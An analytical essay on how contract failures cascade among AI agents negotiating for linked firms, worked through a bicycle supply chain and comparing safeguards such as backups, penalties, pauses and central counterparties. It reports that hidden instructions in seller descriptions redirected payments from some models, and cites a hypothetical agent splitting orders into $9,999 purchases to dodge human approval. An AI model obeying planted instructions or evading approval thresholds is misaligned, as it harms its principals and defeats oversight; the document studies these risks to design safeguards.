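In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a larger market in which agents bought restaurant meals and building services. Microsoft researchers built the software, which lets agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times with models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

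Each customer wanted between one and three items and one or two other features, such as parking. A purchase that lacked even one of these was worth nothing to the customer. When the software showed agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so its result does not show its full ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

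The agents also strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. In many cases, they almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market could gain more by replying quickly than by improving what they sell.

In a supply chain, this habit of accepting the first offer could make many buyers dependent on whichever supplier replied fastest, and that supplier's failure would affect all of them. A bicycle assembler's agent might also accept the first offer of frames before it had secured a customer for the bicycles.

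Some businesses in the simulation used false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions to attract customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often redirected all payments from agents using GPT-4o or two smaller open models. If many firms used the same vulnerable model, one malicious message could mislead all their agents.

Each purchase in the simulation was independent, so one failed purchase could not cause another to fail. Bansal and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the software to study supply chains by letting agents both buy and sell.

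### When different agents make the same mistake

A common-cause failure can start with a fault in a model that many agents share. Using different models would help only if those models made different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing among the wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

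Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore protect less than it appears to.

Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are especially tempting. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer on a typical question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

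A 60% match means that when both models are wrong, they make the same mistake 60% of the time. These figures do not measure how often both models are wrong together. Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work. If a frame builder's agent and a separate checking agent misread a contract in the same way, the checker may well approve the error.

A mistake can also go unnoticed when both parties to a contract make it. Suppose the frame builder's and assembler's agents both read a delivery date as 5 June when it should be 6 May. The frames arrive when both agents expect them, so neither complains. Nobody notices the mistake until the distributor, whose agent read the date correctly, asks for its bicycles.

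Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that is relevant to finding replacement suppliers. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have been rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, every firm rejected about 20% of the applicants. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often the models made mistakes.

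An assembler could have a similar problem if its frame builder dropped out. If the agents of twenty other builders judged orders in similar ways, they might all reject the same unusual one. But Kim and colleagues tested exam questions and ratings of CVs, and agents that negotiate with different costs and order books may disagree more.

### Negotiators already in use

Businesses have used automated negotiators for several years. Walmart, for example, has used software from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. The suppliers' staff negotiate with the software, so a person still decides for one side of the contract. Before agreeing, that person can ask a colleague about a strange request or call the firm's own suppliers, but these checks might not happen if agents negotiated for both sides.

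Few of the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted had connected their agents to one another. When firms do, the risk of a cascade depends on what the agents are allowed to do. An agent that only recommends a deal leaves a person to decide whether to commit. One that can accept terms within set limits may be able to bind its principal immediately, and one that can also cancel contracts could start a cascade itself.

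Limits on price or contract size do not cover every risk to a chain of contracts. An agent with a limit of $20,000 per contract could still commit its principal to $2 million by signing 100 of them. It could also stay within its limit but let a supplier cancel without penalty, which puts the rest of the chain at risk.

Human approval has a related weakness, because the assembler's manager can check whether the price and delivery date suit the assembler but may know no more than the agent about the mill or the city. Even if every firm's manager approves a sensible contract, the contracts can become binding in the wrong order.

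### Why a lack of reported cascades is weak evidence

Reports of cascades between AI agents may be rare because few agents have linked contracts. If each chain of contracts independently had a 5% chance of collapse, it would take 59 chains to bring the chance of seeing no collapses below 5%. Thousands of successful purchases by single agents would not count towards those 59, because none of them tests whether one broken contract causes another to fail.

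Common-cause failures are even harder to rule out. In the earlier example of 100 separate chains, a shared fault made them all collapse in one period out of fifty. If each period were a month, a full year would have a 78% chance of passing without such a collapse. Adding more chains that used the same model would not make a year without a collapse more informative, since the fault would affect them all at once.

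Cascades may also go unrecognised. An assembler that doesn't receive its frames may record only that the frame builder defaulted. It may not know that an AI agent negotiated the builder's contract for tubes, or that a problem at the mill came first. House-sale records also lack this kind of information.

A firm that discovers a cascade has reasons not to disclose it. Publicity could worry customers, weaken the firm's position in a dispute, or reveal flaws in its software. If each cascade had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 35% chance that none of the first ten was reported. A more useful record than public reports would include how many linked contracts agents had signed, how many had failed, and which failed first.

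## Safeguards compared on one worked chain

The bicycle order is simple enough to compare the main safeguards side by side. Each of its six firms gains 10 if all five contracts complete and loses 2 if any fails. The payoffs and failure rates are assumptions, so the results are illustrative.

### Backups and a shared fault

If each of the five contracts is 95% reliable and failures are independent, the order completes 77% of the time. If each contract also has a backup supplier that is 95% reliable, the original and the backup both fail only 0.25% of the time, so the order's completion rate rises to 0.9975⁵, or 98.8%. If a shared fault also disables both an original supplier and its backup in 3% of orders, the rate falls to 0.97 × 0.988, or 95.8%.

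| Arrangement | Order completes | Average gain of the six firms together |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier per link | 77.4% | 43.7 |
| One supplier per link, 3% shared fault | 75.1% | 42.0 |
| Independent backup for each link | 98.8% | 59.1 |
| Backups, 3% shared fault | 95.8% | 57.0 |

Once the firms have backups, the shared fault causes about seven in ten of the remaining collapses. Adding a second backup to every link would raise completion only from 95.8% to 96.9%, while halving the shared fault would raise it to 97.3%. Similarly, Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that when a large group of agents shares a model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from that model below a certain level. Their numbers are also illustrative.

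Firms may also buy too few backups. A backup on link 3 alone is worth 2.8 to the six firms together but less than 0.5 to each of them, so the frame builder and the assembler, who would have to arrange it, would together pay no more than 0.9.

### Five rules for leaving

Suppose the frame builder's agent finds another customer, and the new deal is worth 40. The table compares five rules for what happens if the frame builder leaves.

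| Rule | Who bears the loss | Loss to the other five firms | Delay or locked capital | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free withdrawal | The other five firms | 60 | None | Withdrawals and accidents |
| Penalties paid to neighbours | The mill, distributor and city | 36 | Deposits of 120 | Accidents and offers above 34 |
| Penalties covering the whole chain | The frame builder | 0, if it can pay | Deposits of 360 | Accidents and insolvency |
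| Simultaneous binding | The other five firms, before they start work | 50 | A wait for the slowest firm | Failures after the binding point |
| Ordered performance with backups | The assembler, which pays the backup | The backup's extra charge, if the backup succeeds | About eight weeks, plus backup fees | Shared faults |

With an offer of 40, the frame builder leaves if it would owe its neighbours 24 but stays if it would owe the whole chain 60. The charge for late bond deliveries had a modest effect, which suggests that real penalties may change behaviour less than this.

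Deposits could ensure that firms can pay. To guarantee the neighbour penalties, the mill and the city would each deposit 12 and the other four firms 24 each. To guarantee the penalties for the whole chain, all six would deposit 60 each, or six times the total profit on the order. Over four months at 6% annual interest, the first set of deposits would cost 2.4 and the second 7.2. A bank guarantee or insurance might cost less.

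Under simultaneous binding, if the frame builder leaves before the binding point, each of the other firms misses out on a profit of 10 but saves the 2 it would have spent, provided it has put off all its spending. However, all six firms have to be ready at once, and if each has a 90% chance of being ready on a given day, all six are ready on only 53% of days. After the binding point, the firms still need penalties to discourage withdrawal, because atomic swaps cannot hold frames that don't exist yet.

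With ordered performance, each firm starts work only after it receives the previous firm's goods, much as patients in a kidney chain receive a kidney before their donors give one. If four firms each need two weeks of preparation that they would otherwise do in advance, the order takes eight weeks longer. If both the frame builder and its backup fail, the tube maker may be left with unsold tubes, but the assembler and distributor will not have started work.

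Backups also mean the penalty for leaving should be smaller. Suppose the backup frame builder charges 3 extra. The original frame builder can take its offer of 40 while the other five firms earn 47 between them, for a total of 87 instead of 60. With a 5% chance that the backup fails, the expected harm from leaving is only about 6, so a penalty of 60 would prevent a withdrawal that benefits the group.

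### A shared record of dependencies

A shared record could give agents the information they need to set penalties for the whole chain. For each contract, the record could list which other contracts it depends on, when it becomes binding and how much its failure would cost.

The agents could set the penalties with even less information, without naming any customers. The city's agent tells the distributor's agent that the city would lose 12. The distributor's agent adds its own firm's loss of 12 and passes on a total of 24. The assembler's agent adds another 12 and passes on 36, which is what the frame builder should owe the assembler for leaving.

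But each firm has a reason to exaggerate its loss, because it would receive the compensation. If the city claims 30 instead of 12, the frame builder's total penalty rises from 60 to 78. The frame builder would then refuse an offer of 80, even though accepting it would leave the group better off.

Reid and colleagues suggest a log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each firm signs the records of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the firm vouches for a record but does not prove that the event happened. They also describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove, for example, that its principal has enough money without revealing the balance. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes similar ledgers, with automated monitors to flag possible fraud and systemic risk.

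Experiments with the Beer Game give mixed evidence on whether agents benefit from more information. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) tested teams of DeepSeek and GPT agents. Sharing data on inventories and unfilled orders reduced the median variance of orders by 10% to 41% in chains of similarly able agents. Without shared data, giving one firm further up the chain a stronger model reduced that firm's costs but raised total costs.

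Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, used a central agent to pass selected data to the others. Sharing current customer demand cut total costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini but made more advanced models perform worse than they did with current demand alone. Inventory data helped little and often made the swings in orders worse, unlike in the other study. Firms would therefore need to test which information helps their own agents.

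Disclosure also puts trade secrets at risk and, as in the CT-Bench games, can help a firm demand more if it is hard to replace. Sharing only the total losses would reduce these problems, but a large total could still reveal a long chain or an important customer.

### A central counterparty

A coordinator could also take over the contracts. In financial markets with a central counterparty, buyers and sellers each have a contract with it instead of with each other. In the bicycle order, the central counterparty would buy the frames from the frame builder and sell them to the assembler. If the frame builder left, the assembler would have a claim against the central counterparty.

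*Central Counterparty Risk* (2012) describes a central counterparty's main protections, which are offsetting members' obligations against one another, collecting collateral, and covering remaining losses from a default fund to which all members contribute. Members are then exposed mainly to losses in the shared fund instead of to a trading partner's default.

Central counterparties have a good record in finance. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) article *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) reports that, with one exception, central counterparties sold, closed or transferred Lehman Brothers' derivatives within weeks of its failure without exhausting its collateral. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three failures of central counterparties in 50 years. All three handled long-dated contracts and failed after volatile prices led members to miss demands for more collateral.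 A bicycle order that takes months would also leave time for prices to move.

Members of a central counterparty may bear large losses even when it survives. *Deconstructing default*, published by the futures industry trade association FIA, describes a power trader's default at Nasdaq Clearing in September 2018. The clearing house covered €7 million of the €114 million loss, and the other members' default fund covered the remaining €107 million.

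Central clearing also concentrates risk. CPMI's *Analysis of Central Clearing Interdependencies* (2017), a study by international regulators, found that a few central counterparties held most of the financial resources and a few institutions held most of the exposure. According to Mondaq's *International regulatory groups analyze interconnectedness between CCPs and clearing members*, a later study found that the two largest central counterparties held roughly 40% of the funds paid in advance. BIS's *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018) warns that stress at large banks and central counterparties could be self-reinforcing.

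*Systemic Risks in CCP Networks* (2016), however, found no significant threat of contagion through central counterparties in its model, mainly because the risks were small compared with the capital of the counterparties' large, diversified members. A group of bicycle suppliers would have much less capital.

Suppose a central counterparty promised 10 to each of the five firms that did not cause a collapse. Each collapse would cost it 60. With independent backups, it would pay out about 75 on average for every 100 separate orders. If a shared fault stopped all 100, it would owe 6,000. The counterparty might be able to replace a standard financial contract on the open market, but it couldn't buy made-to-order frames there, so it could protect the firms' money but might not save the order.

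A coordinator that only checks the agents' work would take on less risk. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measurements in which a group of agents was 17.2 times as likely to fail as a single agent when its members worked independently, and 4.4 times as likely with a central coordinator. The bicycle order without backups is about 4.5 times as likely to fail as a single link, because a 5% risk on each link becomes a 23% risk for the whole order. A coordinator could reduce that risk only if it saw the relevant errors in time.

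### Shorter chains

If each contract in a chain is 95% reliable, the chain can have at most two contracts and still complete at least 90% of the time. An independent backup for every contract raises the limit to 42.

Firms can shorten a chain by holding stock. If the assembler already has enough frames, the city's bicycles depend on only two contracts and arrive 90% of the time. If the frames cost 100 and spend four months in storage, interest at 6% a year comes to 2. The higher chance of success is worth 4.6 to the assembler, distributor and city together but 1.5 to the assembler alone, so the assembler would need the others to share the interest cost.

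*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested small AI models in four-firm supply chains and divided the variance of each firm's orders by the variance of customer demand. In the games without a disruption, this ratio rose from 17.5 at the retailer to 130 at the supplier furthest from the customer for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For GPT-6 Luna, it was about 13 at both ends of the chain.

These averages came from only three games per condition, and the results varied greatly. In one game with a fire at the supplier, the supplier's ratio for GPT-6 Luna was 8 in the first run and 134 when Amar repeated the game with the same customer demand and settings. Long and colleagues also found that differences between identical games were larger further up the chain. Both studies used four-firm chains, so they don't show how much limiting the chain's length would help.

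A limit also gives firms a reason to hide dependencies. The assembler could register its contract with the distributor as a separate chain without disclosing that it has no frames. Kidney programmes can enforce their limits because they arrange the chains themselves.

### Pauses and human approval

A pause before a contract becomes binding gives people and agents time to catch mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents restate the terms before committing and that principals have time to intervene before a transaction takes effect. They also suggest pausing trading automatically when many agents start acting the same way.

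Suppose agents' mistakes account for 3 percentage points of the 5% risk on each link, and a pause lets people catch half of them. The order would then be completed 84% of the time instead of 77%. But firms could use the pause to find better deals. If each firm has a 1% chance per day of receiving a better offer and can leave freely, the completion rate falls to 79% with a one-day pause and 74% with a two-day pause.

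A collapse during the pause does less damage than one after work begins. A rule that let firms leave only to correct a mistake would preserve more of the benefit, but someone would have to decide what counts as a mistake. The pauses should also end together, or neighbouring contracts will again bind at different times.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, monitoring and intervention during operation cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster. One assumption is that these controls cannot stop the irreversible step itself. The result therefore applies to an alarm that sounds after the contracts become binding, but not to a pause that prevents the agents from signing.

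Human approval makes a person responsible for the final check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* points out that approving every action would defeat much of the purpose of delegating work to an agent. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring approval only for important actions, such as purchases above a set value.

Such limits can fail too. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, purchases above $10,000 need approval, so an agent splits a large order into purchases of $9,999. In another, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks. A manager who reviewed only the truck bookings might approve them because they matched the production plan. Approval is more useful before other agents act on the forecast.

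Automatic spending limits can complement human approval. In Long and colleagues' simulations, a fixed budget for each agent reduced total costs by 25% to 41% for three models but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which already performed well. The budgets prevented excessive orders, but the simulations did not test whether budgets prevented firms from leaving contracts.

### Agents built on different models

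A backup supplier helps less if its agent makes the same mistakes as the original supplier's agent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

If failures of the original and backup suppliers were equally correlated, both would fail 3.5% of the time instead of 0.25%. The bicycle order would be completed 84% of the time, down from 98.8% with independent backups. This estimate is pessimistic because some failures, such as a workshop fire, do not depend on the model.

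A backup's independence can matter more than its quality. An independent backup that was only 80% reliable would still let the order complete 95% of the time. Asking the same model repeatedly is a poor substitute for an independent backup. When Long and colleagues had a model generate 10 or 100 answers for each decision and choose the most common one, its orders remained just as variable.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence either. Kim and colleagues found two models, from Google and Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also warns about dependence on a few cloud providers, whose failure could stop several models at once.

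A rule requiring different models would need a way to measure how much models differ. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions researchers include. Tests on exam questions may therefore be of little use in predicting whether two agents would misread the same delivery clause.

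### Liability for losses along the chain

Clear liability can give firms a reason to pay for backups. Suppose the frame builder must compensate the other five firms whenever a failure of its link, even an accidental one, is the only reason the order collapses. It would pay about 2.4 per order on average. A backup on link 3 would then be worth 2.8 to the frame builder, as much as it is worth to the whole group. Without liability, it is worth less than 0.5 to the frame builder.

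Liability is harder to assign when several links fail. If the mill and the frame builder fail on the same day, each can argue that the order would have collapsed anyway. If a faulty model causes both failures, its provider may bear some responsibility. A fault that stopped 100 orders would cost the firms 7,200, and they would bear most of this loss if their contract limited the provider's liability to its fees.

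The firms could agree in advance how to divide such losses. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that the parties record each assumption their protections depend on, the evidence for it, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. Insurance could cover losses that a firm can't pay, but the insurer would face the same problem as a central counterparty if many orders failed together.

### Machine-readable agent contracts

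Several proposals would put contract terms into a form that software can check or enforce. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a framework contract between organisations whose agents deal with each other. It covers liability, guarantees, the withdrawal of an agent's authority and what happens if an agent fails. Software rejects requests outside the agreed scope. Such a contract could prevent unauthorised deals and speed up the search for a replacement agent, but it covers only the organisations that sign it.

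*Proof-Carrying Contracts* would require an agent to supply a mathematical proof that each action complies with its contract. In one example, software prevents a travel agency's agent from committing more than €2,000 and releases a separate €300 payment once the agent has booked the hotels and obtained the visa. This addresses overspending and a client's refusal to pay for completed work. The system covers one agent under one contract and could not make a failed supplier deliver.

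*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) focuses on limiting the time, money and computing power that agents use. It cites two agents that got stuck in a loop for eleven days and contributed to a $47,000 bill. In the proposed system, the budgets that an agent gives to other agents cannot exceed its own. Models processed 90% less text in tests on repeated tasks. Such limits would contain runaway spending but would not stop the frame builder from leaving for a better offer.

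Other proposals deal with what happens after the work is done. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a clearing system that checks the evidence, assigns fault, estimates the loss and sends payment instructions. Payments remain provisional until the system has resolved any conflicts and the appeal period has ended. This could settle disputes about who broke the chain of bicycle contracts, but if each firm needed a final payment before it could pay the next, five three-day appeal periods would add 15 days.

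*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard for escrow, collateral and compensation claims. It notes that users of AI agents usually pay in advance and bear the remaining risk. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents that break a contract could also lose deposits of computing credits, but leaves the detailed rules to future work. Both ideas could help with compensation, though deposits large enough to cover a whole chain would be expensive.

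Chen and Parker, in *Composable Contracts for Multi-Agent Coordination*, propose programmable contracts that combine into sequences of interdependent tasks. This design most closely matches the structure of the bicycle order. Link 4 could be a contract that binds only once link 3 does, but the assembler would still need another source of frames if the frame builder's workshop burned down.
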